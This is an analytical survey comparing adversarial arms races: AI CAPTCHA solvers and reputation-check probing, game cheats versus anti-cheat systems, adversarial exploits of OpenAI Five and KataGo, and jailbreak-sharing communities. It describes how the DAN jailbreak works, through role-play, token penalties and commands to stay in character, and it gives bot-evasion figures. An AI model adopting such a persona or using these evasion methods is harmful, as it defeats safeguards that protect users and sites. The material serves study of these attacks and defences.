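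General AI models don't need such training, but they did badly at first. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a collection of 20 kinds of interactive puzzle, the best agents trailed people by 53 percentage points. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reports a 47% success rate on the same collection, using a system built for the task around a 2025 model. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) tested models on a different set, where GPT-5.4 scored 57% and a smaller open model improved from 39% to 84% after training on CAPTCHAs.

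The highest average is in *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles across ten types. Four of the eight agents solved every text puzzle, but the best agent solved only 56% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in order. The sets of puzzles differ too much for these figures to show a trend, and more capable models have come out since.

An attacker doesn't need a leading model. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions using two free image models, which they ran on an ordinary laptop without training them. In offline tests, the models got only 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other exactly right, but Google seems to accept some answers that aren't exactly right, and it gives a visitor who fails another puzzle. Successful sessions took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds.

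They also wrote plain-language instructions for an AI assistant, Claude Code, which solved 95.5% of the easier type offline. It was often too slow for live sessions, and its answers cost an average of $150 to $268 per thousand, depending on the type. People had charged as little as $1 per thousand in 2010. On price alone, an attacker would choose the free models.

AI has also changed the economics that once made hiring people the better option. Sivakorn and Gottlieb had an AI assistant write the code for their free solver. At 2010 wages, if developing a solver cost $100 instead of $10,000, it would pay for itself after 200,000 correct answers instead of 20 million.

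Changing the puzzle may disrupt solvers less than it used to. Salman and Bicakci combined Plesner's fast detector with a slower general model that took over when the detector was unsure. Together they passed all 100 sessions on Google's demonstration page. The general model's answers could also be used to train the detector, which learned to recognise 96% of taxis from ten pictures, taken from about two puzzles.

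Salman and Bicakci then tested a defense in which the site uses a gradient-based attack against the detector, which is possible because the detector is public. Tiny changes to the photos cut the detector's accuracy from 83% to zero, but the general model's only from 79% to 75%. Retraining the detector on the general model's answers to about 1,800 altered photos raised its accuracy to 57%. In a simulated year with new alterations every month, its accuracy recovered to an average of about 62% after each retraining. The simulation covered only altered photos of familiar objects, and a site could still switch to a different kind of puzzle.

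### What attackers learn from a reputation check

Bursztein and colleagues suggested in 2014 that sites should also consider who was solving the puzzle, and give suspicious visitors harder ones. reCAPTCHA now checks a visitor's browser, cookies and browsing history. Visitors rated as low-risk only have to tick a box, and the rest get picture puzzles. A newer version, reCAPTCHA v3, runs in the background and gives the website a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the visitor is to be human.

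This makes it harder for attackers to practise in private. Anyone can test a program on downloaded photos of buses, but attackers have to use Google's live system to find out how likely it is to treat a particular browser as a bot. Each test also risks increasing that likelihood. When Plesner's team stopped using a VPN, which hides a computer's real address, reCAPTCHA blocked their solver completely after 20 runs.

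Showing more puzzles to suspicious visitors gives attackers a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Plesner's solver normally needed a median of two puzzles. It needed five without cookies from a real user, seven with straight mouse movements, and 13 with no simulated mouse movement. An attacker can use such counts to learn which parts of a disguise are worth keeping.

The counts are hard to interpret, though. Salman and Bicakci's solver also needed a median of only two puzzles, even though it moved the mouse in straight lines and had no cookies. They attribute this to its use of screenshots instead of the browser-automation software that Plesner's team used, which websites can detect. Google may also have changed its system between the two studies.

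Sivakorn and Gottlieb had similar trouble explaining their failed sessions, most of which reached the 20-puzzle limit. They blame Google's continuing suspicion in one place and the harder type of puzzle in another, since sessions made up mostly of that type succeeded only 86–88% of the time. An attacker who sees another puzzle can't easily tell whether the last answer was wrong or the browser looked suspicious.

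reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor neither a puzzle nor the score. An attacker could presumably still collect scores by running a website that uses it, much as spammers opened accounts with the mail services they wanted to reach. When the score is inconclusive, the site can fall back on a picture puzzle, but free software can usually solve it, so a bot with a poor reputation can still get through.

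## Game cheats against anti-cheat systems

Some game companies wait days or weeks after detecting a cheat before banning the player, so that whoever wrote the cheat can't tell what led to its detection. A bot's owner, by contrast, finds out within seconds whether a site has let the bot in, even if Google hides the visitor's score.

The two main kinds of cheat in online shooting games are the *wallhack*, which shows the player where opponents are hiding, and the *aimbot*, which aims the gun. Many cheaters buy their cheats. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, surveyed 80 websites that sell cheats by subscription for about $10 to $240 a month. From the sites' traffic and typical online purchase rates, they estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and sales of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. These estimates may be too low, because payment records from a lawsuit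 showed that one site had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, when the same method would have predicted at most 3,699.

Few countries have laws against cheating in games, so sites that sell cheats take credit cards and post customer reviews. The cheat developers work commercially but have no inside access, and hobbyists on public forums work on the same problems. *Playing by Unwritten Rules*, a thesis on cheating, examines two of these forums, MPGH and UnknownCheats, which together hold over 7 million posts.

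Customers contribute to the search too, because every match they play tests the cheat. Most of the sites have a status page showing whether each cheat currently works and whether anti-cheat software detects it. Buyers can check the page before playing, much as forum readers check whether a jailbreak still works.

### Ways to detect a cheat

The oldest common method is *signature detection*, in which a program on the player's computer looks for pieces of code from known cheats. Valve, which makes the Counter-Strike games and runs Steam, the largest PC game store, has had such a system, Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC), since 2002. In a July 2024 copy of its documentation for game developers, Valve compared VAC to a virus scanner and said it looked only for cheats that a game's developer had reported.

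A signature can't match a cheat that nobody has reported, so a cheat with a dozen users may last longer than one with thousands. Sharing a cheat helps other attackers, but it can also get the cheat reported and detected. Valve asks the public to send in cheats, "especially private cheats".

Another weakness of signature detection is that it runs on the cheater's own machine. This gives cheat developers more than black-box access, since they can take the software apart and watch what it does. Companies scramble the code to slow them down. Many have also moved their anti-cheat software into the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which can see and control everything else on the computer, so an ordinary program can't easily hide from it.

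A third method is to study how people play rather than inspect their computers. The company's servers record how each player moves and shoots, and a model trained on past cheaters looks for suspicious patterns. Cheat developers can't take this detector apart because they never get a copy of it.

### How a delayed ban works

Valve's documentation said that Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) was meant to make it "hard for the cheating community to know" whether a cheat was being detected. When VAC detected a cheat, Valve marked the account but delayed the ban. The usual wait is a few days to a week, according to *Valve Anti-Cheat* on the Valve Developer Community wiki. Valve's *I've been VAC banned* says that the company also refuses to tell banned players which program caused the ban.

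Suppose a developer releases a cheat on Monday and VAC detects it that evening but doesn't ban anyone yet. On Thursday the developer releases a second version that reads the game's memory differently, and on the following Monday a third that starts up in a new way. The bans come two days later, when most customers have used all three versions. VAC may have detected only the first, in which case the developer has already fixed the problem, or it may have detected all three. The developer knows that something went wrong within the past ten days but can't tell which change, if any, fixed it.

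The delay also slows deliberate testing. Suppose a developer tests one version at a time for eight hours a day. If detection leads to a ban within an hour, a version that survives the hour is probably safe, and the developer can test 8 × 30 = 240 versions in a month. If the ban takes three days, the developer can test ten, and if it takes two weeks, two.

A developer with 120 spare accounts could still test 240 versions a month by running 120 at once, but would have to choose the first 120 before seeing any results. Each account may also cost money. Collins and colleagues found that Overwatch 2 required a new phone number for every account, and some companies ban the computer itself, identifying it by the serial numbers of its parts.

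Delaying bans harms honest players. A cheater who plays three matches a day for two weeks before being banned plays 42 matches. At five opponents per match, that spoils the game for 210 opponents, some of them counted twice. A ban after an hour would reduce that to five or ten.

A *ban wave* is players' term for a company issuing its delayed bans together. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Bans Nearly 100,000 Cheaters Over Two Days* describes one from July 2018, and infers from the timing that Valve had saved up the bans. A wave hides from a cheat's developer when the cheat was detected and which change would have avoided detection, though the developer will still learn that it was detected, because hundreds of the cheat's customers will complain on the same afternoon.

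Delaying bans can also hide their cause from innocent people. In *The Social Implications of having a VAC Ban*, Miller, who denies having cheated, describes suspecting a Windows update from the day before his ban, not knowing that VAC bans were delayed. Delay also means that a faulty check can affect many players before anyone complains. VAC once banned over 12,000 players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 because Steam had updated some of the game's files while they were playing. Valve reversed the bans and gave each player two copies of another game.

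The March 2026 version of Valve's *Anti-Cheat Integration* documentation no longer has a passage on delayed bans, and Valve now bans some Counter-Strike players in the middle of a match.

### What stronger defences do to prices and downtime

Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for every game they looked at, and wanted to know whether anti-cheat software makes any difference. They wrote 14 small tests that each did one thing cheats do, such as altering a game file or attaching a debugger, and ran them against 11 popular shooting games. They ranked the games by how many tests the software blocked or punished, and how severely. They then recorded what 21 sites charged for cheats, and checked the status pages of nine sites for 37 days.

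| Game, strongest anti-cheat first | Where the anti-cheat runs | Cheats followed | Average share of time working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 17 | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 29 | 70% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 9 | 88% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 16 | 83% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 17 | 83% |
| Overwatch 2 | Ordinary program | 10 | 74% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 25 | 77% |
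| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 15 | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Ordinary program | 11 | 86% |
| Team Fortress 2 | Ordinary program | 1 | 100% |
| Battlefield 1 | Mostly on the server | 3 | 98% |

The price of a cheat correlated strongly with the strength of the anti-cheat software (0.95) but hardly at all with the number of people playing the game (−0.10). As with solved CAPTCHAs, the price reflects how hard it is to get past the defence. Cheats also tended to have shorter working times against stronger anti-cheat software (−0.77).

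The result for prices is striking, but it is based on 11 games and a ranking that Collins and colleagues devised. The result for working time depends heavily on the games at the two ends of the table. Between Battlefield 2042 and Warzone, there is no sign that stronger anti-cheat software kept cheats out of action for longer, and if anything the order is reversed. An ordinary update can also break a cheat that nobody has detected, so cheats for frequently updated games will show more downtime.

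Sellers' status pages are an imperfect source too. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, although customer reviews limit this, and a seller can honestly list a cheat as undetected when it has already been detected but the bans haven't been issued. For games that delay bans, the pages probably overstate how well cheats evade detection.

After a small fix to The Finals, half of the cheats that Collins and colleagues were following went down within a day. A few days later, a larger patch with changes to the game's anti-cheat policy took five cheats offline, and they came back after two to seven days. That is roughly how long a commercial cheat developer takes for one iteration against a new defence, much longer than the minutes a person needs to reword a prompt.

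Cheat developers still work fast enough to keep customers supplied. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked throughout the 37 days. A Valorant cheater whose cheat was down half the time could have bought another. Strong anti-cheat software made cheating more expensive and less convenient, which presumably put some people off, but it didn't stop anyone who was prepared to pay and switch cheats.

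### The argument over the kernel

Vanguard, the anti-cheat software for Valorant, loads into the operating system's kernel when the computer starts and keeps running whether or not anyone is playing. Its release drew a strong backlash from players, who objected that a games company had no business running software with that much power over their computers all day. They had to trust the company not to look at private files and not to make mistakes, since an attacker who finds a flaw in a kernel program may get the same power. Even a minor bug in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

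The technical case for running anti-cheat software in the kernel is that cheats got there first. Windows normally loads a program into the kernel only if it carries an approved digital signature, but cheat developers exploit flaws in some approved programs to load their own code. Anti-cheat software outside the kernel may then fail to detect the cheat. Software that starts with the game may also miss a cheat that has already run and removed its traces.

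Three of the same researchers put the security argument more provocatively in *Watching the Watchers*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in which they promised to explain why "a computer is almost never as secure as when playing Fortnite" (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025). The claim has some merit, since malware uses the same flawed programs that the anti-cheat software blocks. But it addresses only the worry about outsiders, so it doesn't reassure a player who distrusts the games company.

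Anti-cheat software also doesn't strictly need to run in the kernel to be effective. Overwatch 2, which has no kernel software, did better in the tests than two games that do, and cheats for it were expensive. Warzone's kernel software detected none of the tests run in the kernel. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) lists secure hardware as another option, but Collins and colleagues point out that a game relying on it would exclude everyone whose computer lacks it.

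Some cheats may avoid kernel-level detection altogether. A program that works only from the screen image, using the kind of image model that now solves CAPTCHAs, doesn't have to read the game's memory. If it runs on a second computer, a scanner on the first can find only the mouse movements.

### Learning from play: VACnet

Valve turned to those movements in 2016, when Counter-Strike: Global Offensive players were complaining about cheating far more than anything else. John McDonald, a Valve programmer, described the result at the Game Developers Conference in 2018. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* gives the details.

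The system, VACnet, started with aimbots because they act at a known moment, when the player shoots. For each shot, it recorded how the player's aim moved from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and whether the shot hit. Because a single good shot doesn't prove cheating, the model considered 140 shots from eight rounds of play and estimated how likely a human jury would be to convict the player.

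Under a Valve scheme called Overwatch (unrelated to the game of that name), juries of experienced players watched recordings of suspects and voted on whether they had cheated. Cases reported by other players led to a conviction 15–30% of the time, compared with 80–95% for cases from VACnet, Valve's automated cheat detector. Checking every player in 600,000 matches a day took about four minutes of processing per match, which kept about 1,700 processors busy around the clock, and Valve bought twice that many.

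The conviction rates show that reviewers usually agreed with VACnet's reports, but not how many cheaters it missed. A system that reports only the most blatant cases will have a high conviction rate however many others it lets through. VACnet was trained on the reviewers' votes, so it learned to recognise what looks like cheating to an experienced player, and a cheat that could fool the reviewers had a good chance of fooling the model too.

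Valve kept the reports from players partly because VACnet, if it had chosen all the cases, would have gone on finding the kinds of cheating it could already detect. Players reported new cheats, reviewers convicted the cheaters, and Valve added those cases to the next round of training. The conviction rate could approach 100% just after retraining, until cheaters adapted. It stayed at 99% for a while in a two-against-two mode where Valve had introduced VACnet quietly because, according to McDonald, cheaters didn't know it was there.

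McDonald admitted that subtle cheats remained difficult to detect, and the market moved toward them. Collins and colleagues found that by 2024, aimbots that imitated a human player's aim had largely replaced ones that snapped instantly onto a target. A developer can get past a signature scanner by rewriting the code without weakening the cheat, but getting past VACnet may require weakening it, because VACnet looks for the advantage the cheat gives.

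### Bans in the middle of a match

That difference may explain why Valve has become less secretive. In Counter-Strike 2, the current game, a system called VAC Live cancels a match when it detects a cheater. Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system* reports that in May 2026 the game also began to name VACnet in its ban messages and to show who had been banned. A cheat developer can now learn within minutes that a cheat was detected, but if it was detected because its aim was too good, the developer has to make it aim less well.

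This works only while cheaters can't bypass the check itself. Some could until July 2026, when Valve fixed a bug that had let them avoid VACnet, according to PlayGround.ru's *VAC ожил*. Fast bans also make mistakes more visible. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports that in January Valve confirmed it had wrongly banned a small number of people, and reversed the bans.

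In August Valve invited selected players to label three-minute clips of suspicious play as training data, this time without any direct effect on the suspects. From 9 October, players began reporting a surge of bans during matches. *Читеры в панике* (Antipov, 2026) describes sellers telling customers to stay out of Premier, the ranked mode, and warning that even cautious settings were no longer safe. One forum post put the risk of a ban at 99.9% but gave no data. Valve had not confirmed any update, and some of the interrupted matches may have led only to suspensions of about a day. Sellers lose money when they tell customers not to play, so their warnings are better evidence of the risk than the forum post's figure.

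Ban totals are hard to interpret because a rise can mean either better detection or more cheating. They may also combine different offences. According to *Delta Force Reports 1,419 10-Year Bans* (Kicevski, 2026), the shooting game Delta Force banned 1,419 players for ten years in the first week of September 2026. It also banned 116,764 accounts that week for "economic security", which presumably means abuse of the game's economy, not aimbots.

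Players' encounters with cheaters are a more direct measure. In early December, GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reported that blatant cheaters, once found in one of every three Counter-Strike 2 matches, had almost vanished. That figure would not include someone who uses a wallhack sparingly and misses a few shots on purpose, because other players can count only the blatant cheaters.

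## Players against game-playing AI: Dota 2 and Go

People can attack a game-playing AI using only legal moves. They have done so against two systems that could beat the best human players, one at the video game Dota 2 and one at the board game Go. Dota 2 players found the weaknesses themselves, but nobody seems to have found a comparable weakness in the Go system until researchers trained a program to look for one. People then learned the technique from the program's games.

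### The one-on-one bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero. Streams of weak, computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march along three lanes towards the enemy base and attack the towers that guard it. In one-on-one matches, the first player to kill the other's hero twice or destroy a tower wins.

In 2017 OpenAI trained a bot to play one-on-one Dota 2, mostly through *self-play*, in which copies of the bot play each other. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot beat several professionals that August, including Sumail, the top one-on-one player, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. Another professional, Pajkatt, lost 2–1 but won a game by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. The bot was good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand, so Pajkatt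 could lure it into fights and outlast it. OpenAI added the early wand to the purchases available in training, and two days later the bot beat one of the world's best players 10–0.

At The International, the yearly Dota 2 world championship, OpenAI let people try to beat its bot by any means they liked. They played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

The strangest method was to avoid fighting the bot. A player ran to the spot where the bot's creeps appear, got them to give chase, and repeated this until dozens were following the player around the map. With hardly any creeps to protect it, the bot's tower gradually fell. Another method used two cheap items, one that slows an opponent and one that speeds up its owner. The player could then catch the bot's hero early, kill it, and use the head start to kill it again. The last method took much more skill. Several strong players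 killed the bot at the very start of the game by hitting it with three to five damaging spells in quick succession.

Winning by accurate spells is close to ordinary good play, but the other two methods exploited gaps in self-play. No copy of the bot had a reason to lead creeps around the map, so the bot never had to learn how to respond. OpenAI thought it could fix all three problems the way it had fixed the wand, but it expected the five-a-side game to produce too many odd situations for that approach. OpenAI did not say how many of the 1,000 games people won.

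### The Arena

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for Dota 2, could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. On 13 April it beat the world champions 2–0. From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play with it or against it in an event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) wanted to find out how exploitable it was. In a blog post just before the Arena opened, Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, players' term for a trick that beats an unprepared opponent.

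*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. It won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. That rate slightly overstates how well it played, because its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them straight after the teams chose their heroes. It won 99.0% of the games that people played to the end.

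Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, after 459 games and just over six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

Only 29 teams won any games, and one of them won ten. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, a team would have needed about 1,700 games to win ten. GamesBeat reports a 24% win rate for the teams that won at least once. If that is their combined rate, they played about 175 games, and the other 3,164 teams played about 7,080 games without a win. The crowd's size helped mainly because a large crowd was more likely to include the few teams that could win.

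ONE Esports describes the strategy that the team with ten wins used throughout. The players split up to attack along different lanes and avoided team fights, which OpenAI Five usually won. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage without creeps nearby. They also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape ambushes or to attack a building and then flee. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient, the building whose loss ends the game. The players bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient quickly once they could reach it.

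Players discussed weaknesses like these on Reddit and Discord, but knowing about them was not enough to win. The 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average skill rating of 6,500, at a time when 5,000 put a player in roughly the top 5%. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that works on bots with hand-written rules. Irpan was right that somebody would find a strategy the system couldn't handle, but winning with it took skill.

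OpenAI Five did not learn from its defeats. Self-play may have continued during the event, since Berner and colleagues date the end of training to 22 April, but OpenAI trained the system only on games between bots. A strategy that worked on Friday was therefore likely to work on Sunday. More training would not have removed every weakness, because some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, followed fixed rules that OpenAI had written, though Brockman thought the system could have learned to cope with invisibility.

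OpenAI counted 10.7 years of public play, and GamesBeat reports that self-play produced about as much data every 12 minutes. At OpenAI's average of 250 years of self-play a day, 12 minutes would produce only about two years. The figures agree if the 10.7 years counts each person's time separately, so that a one-hour game with five people counts as five hours. Most of the public play was also in cooperative games, with the AI as a teammate. If each lasted 45 minutes, the competitive games that people finished add up to about four months of play, or two minutes of training. In those games, players found a strategy that OpenAI Five was not prepared for after 45,000 years of self-play.

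### Training a program to beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its *liberties*. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo, a free Go program released in 2019, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The search is usually measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any person.

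Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it couldn't learn, and had the adversary play against it repeatedly. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. To plan ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely replies. This is somewhat more than black-box access, although the adversary had no access to the network's weights or gradients.

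A beginner that plays a champion loses every game, which gives it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger opponent once it was winning more than half of its games. They also trained it to predict details such as which player would end up controlling each point, so it learned something even from the games it lost.

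The adversary first beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into passing as if the game were settled. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, much of KataGo's territory did not count because a few of the adversary's stones remained in it. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched version.

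The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, when KataGo takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. This was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, which would take one person 115 years of nonstop play at an hour per game.

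Even so, the adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records two games in which Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. It had learned only to set a trap for KataGo, and its moves are bad against anyone who doesn't fall into that trap.

This is also the best evidence that the adversary exploits a specific flaw. A high win rate alone would not show this, because a program can also win by being better at the game. For example, OpenAI trained a second Dota 2 system from scratch on the final version of the software, using about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI Five had used, and it beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

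### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary first places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then builds a looser wall outside the ring and starts to fill the ring's liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would. But it plays elsewhere, often estimating its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or two before it loses the ring.

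David Wu, KataGo's author, proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online introduction to the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, the network might in effect pass a running total from stone to stone. The total stops at the end of a line of stones, but in a ring it can keep going round and count the same liberties again, so that a group with six liberties appears to have 12 or 18. Big rings of this kind probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 normal games, so self-play rarely exposed the mistake. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

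Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's suggestion about the network. They trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, yet an adversary with some additional training beat it in 78% of games, again by capturing a ring. This result is consistent with Wu's other suggestion, that self-play contains too few rings, though a different or much deeper network might still have avoided the problem.

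### People learn the trick

Kellin Pelrine, another co-author, studied the adversary's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. Pelrine is a strong amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. On a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available, which used KataGo. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring as planned, but the bot still had enough points to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a top human player would expect to beat anyone.

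The trick worked on other programs too. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, while Pelrine won six of nine. Nine games is a small sample, and the adversary was at a disadvantage because it predicted Leela Zero's moves as if they were KataGo's. But a person who understands why the ring is captured can probably adjust more easily when an opponent replies differently. Other people have since used ring attacks against several leading programs, so the method doesn't depend on Pelrine.

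To win this way, a player has to surround the ring without letting it break out, while staying close enough on points for the capture to decide the game. Someone who can't already do both against a strong opponent won't win just by knowing about rings.

### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions with rings on the board. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Researchers then trained the adversary further against newer versions of KataGo, and it started winning again.

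| KataGo version | Time spent training on rings | Latest ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% |

The rise after May 2023 shows that retraining hadn't solved the problem, but not that KataGo was getting worse, because the attacks were trained by different methods and for different amounts of time. Before the May 2024 version, Wu had even added positions from the attacks on the previous version to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues overcame this by training an adversary they already had for about 290 more GPU-days, after which it built larger rings. People find the variants much alike and equally easy to stop, but KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule.

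Another adversary exploited a different flaw through the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones to set up the capture of one in return. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

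Tseng and colleagues then tried to get ahead of attackers. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing and without seeing any of the earlier rounds, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. That adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence did help. However, the hardened version was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo.

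In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A defender who wants to cover every variant has to run all those searches, while an attacker needs only one variant that the defender has missed.

The later attacks are harder for people to copy. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the new ring attacks at 512 visits. The version with larger rings was easier and worked at 4,096 visits after two failures. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. Attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift, even though the positions looked right. The researchers suspect that the attack also depends on how KataGo compares the value of moves across the board, which a person can't see. People can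 readily copy a machine's discovery when they can put the idea behind it into words, but that apparently isn't possible with the gift attack.

### Why players missed the ring

The players in the Arena needed few games because they already knew so much about Dota. They had long used split attacks and invisibility against one another, so a team only had to find out which familiar tactics OpenAI Five handled badly. The Go adversary started from random play and needed a million games. But it also had not learned to avoid the moves that good players avoid, such as letting a stronger opponent surround their stones, which is usually a mistake.

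KataGo's win estimates would also have discouraged players. Many use the program to analyse their games, and anyone who tried the ring would have seen KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stay near 99% almost to the end, and might well have given up. The adversary's training rewarded it for the final result, so a plan that looked hopeless for 200 moves could still count as a success.

The two cases don't allow a fair comparison of how well people and machines find flaws. People came to the Arena to break OpenAI Five, whereas most KataGo users presumably wanted to improve at Go, and few may have been looking for a flaw. Wang and colleagues say only that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited the ring before. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against OpenAI Five either, so nobody knows what a machine would have found there.

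A match in July 2026 shows how quickly a person can adjust when there is something to gain. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo for prize money and a car, with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly. For the second, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin chose a long, well-studied opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the decider by 11.5. The conditions favoured Shin, who had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Neither report mentions a ring, and Shin won by finding a better way to protect a lead after one defeat, not by finding a flaw in KataGo's play.

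## Jailbreak communities, from DAN to 2026

Jailbreaks are easier to pass on than the ring trick for beating KataGo, because they are only text. Anyone can paste a stranger's prompt into a chatbot and, when it stops working, change a few words and try again. Someone who has learned the ring trick still has to play Go well to use it.

People started sharing jailbreak prompts almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user asks ChatGPT to play DAN, an AI character that has escaped its rules, and says over and over that DAN can answer anything. If ChatGPT slips out of the role, the user tells it to get back into character. Some versions add a game in which DAN starts with ten tokens, loses five for every refusal and gains five for every answer. The user also tells DAN to make something up when it doesn't know the answer,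 so even a successful jailbreak could produce nonsense.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced DAN's spread as part of the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts shared online. The earliest copy they found appeared on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit group for swapping prompts. A month later, variants were appearing in other Reddit groups and on the chat service Discord, where people join private groups by invitation. By 11 October, when the last one appeared, 39 accounts had posted DAN or a close variant.

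### Who shared the prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit groups, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (79%) shared only once. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the people were amateurs. That is plausible, though one person can have several accounts and a professional may post only once.

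A much smaller group of 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They shared about 250 in all, an average of nine each and nearly a fifth of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4. A few teams likewise accounted for far more than their share of the wins against OpenAI Five.

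Most people wrote jailbreaks for the most popular model. On FlowGPT, a website where users have to say which model a prompt is for, 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. But the prompts often worked on other models too. The best of them succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97% of the time on ChatGLM, a Chinese model.

### Families of copied text

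Shen and colleagues report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. The term comes from community detection, a standard method for finding clusters in a network.

To build the network, they compared all 986,310 pairs of the 1,405 prompts by *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which produced about 4,500 links. An algorithm then picked out sets of prompts with many links to one another and few to the rest. These "communities" therefore group people by the wording of their prompts, which strangers could share by copying the same text, and not by whether they were friends or used the same Discord server.

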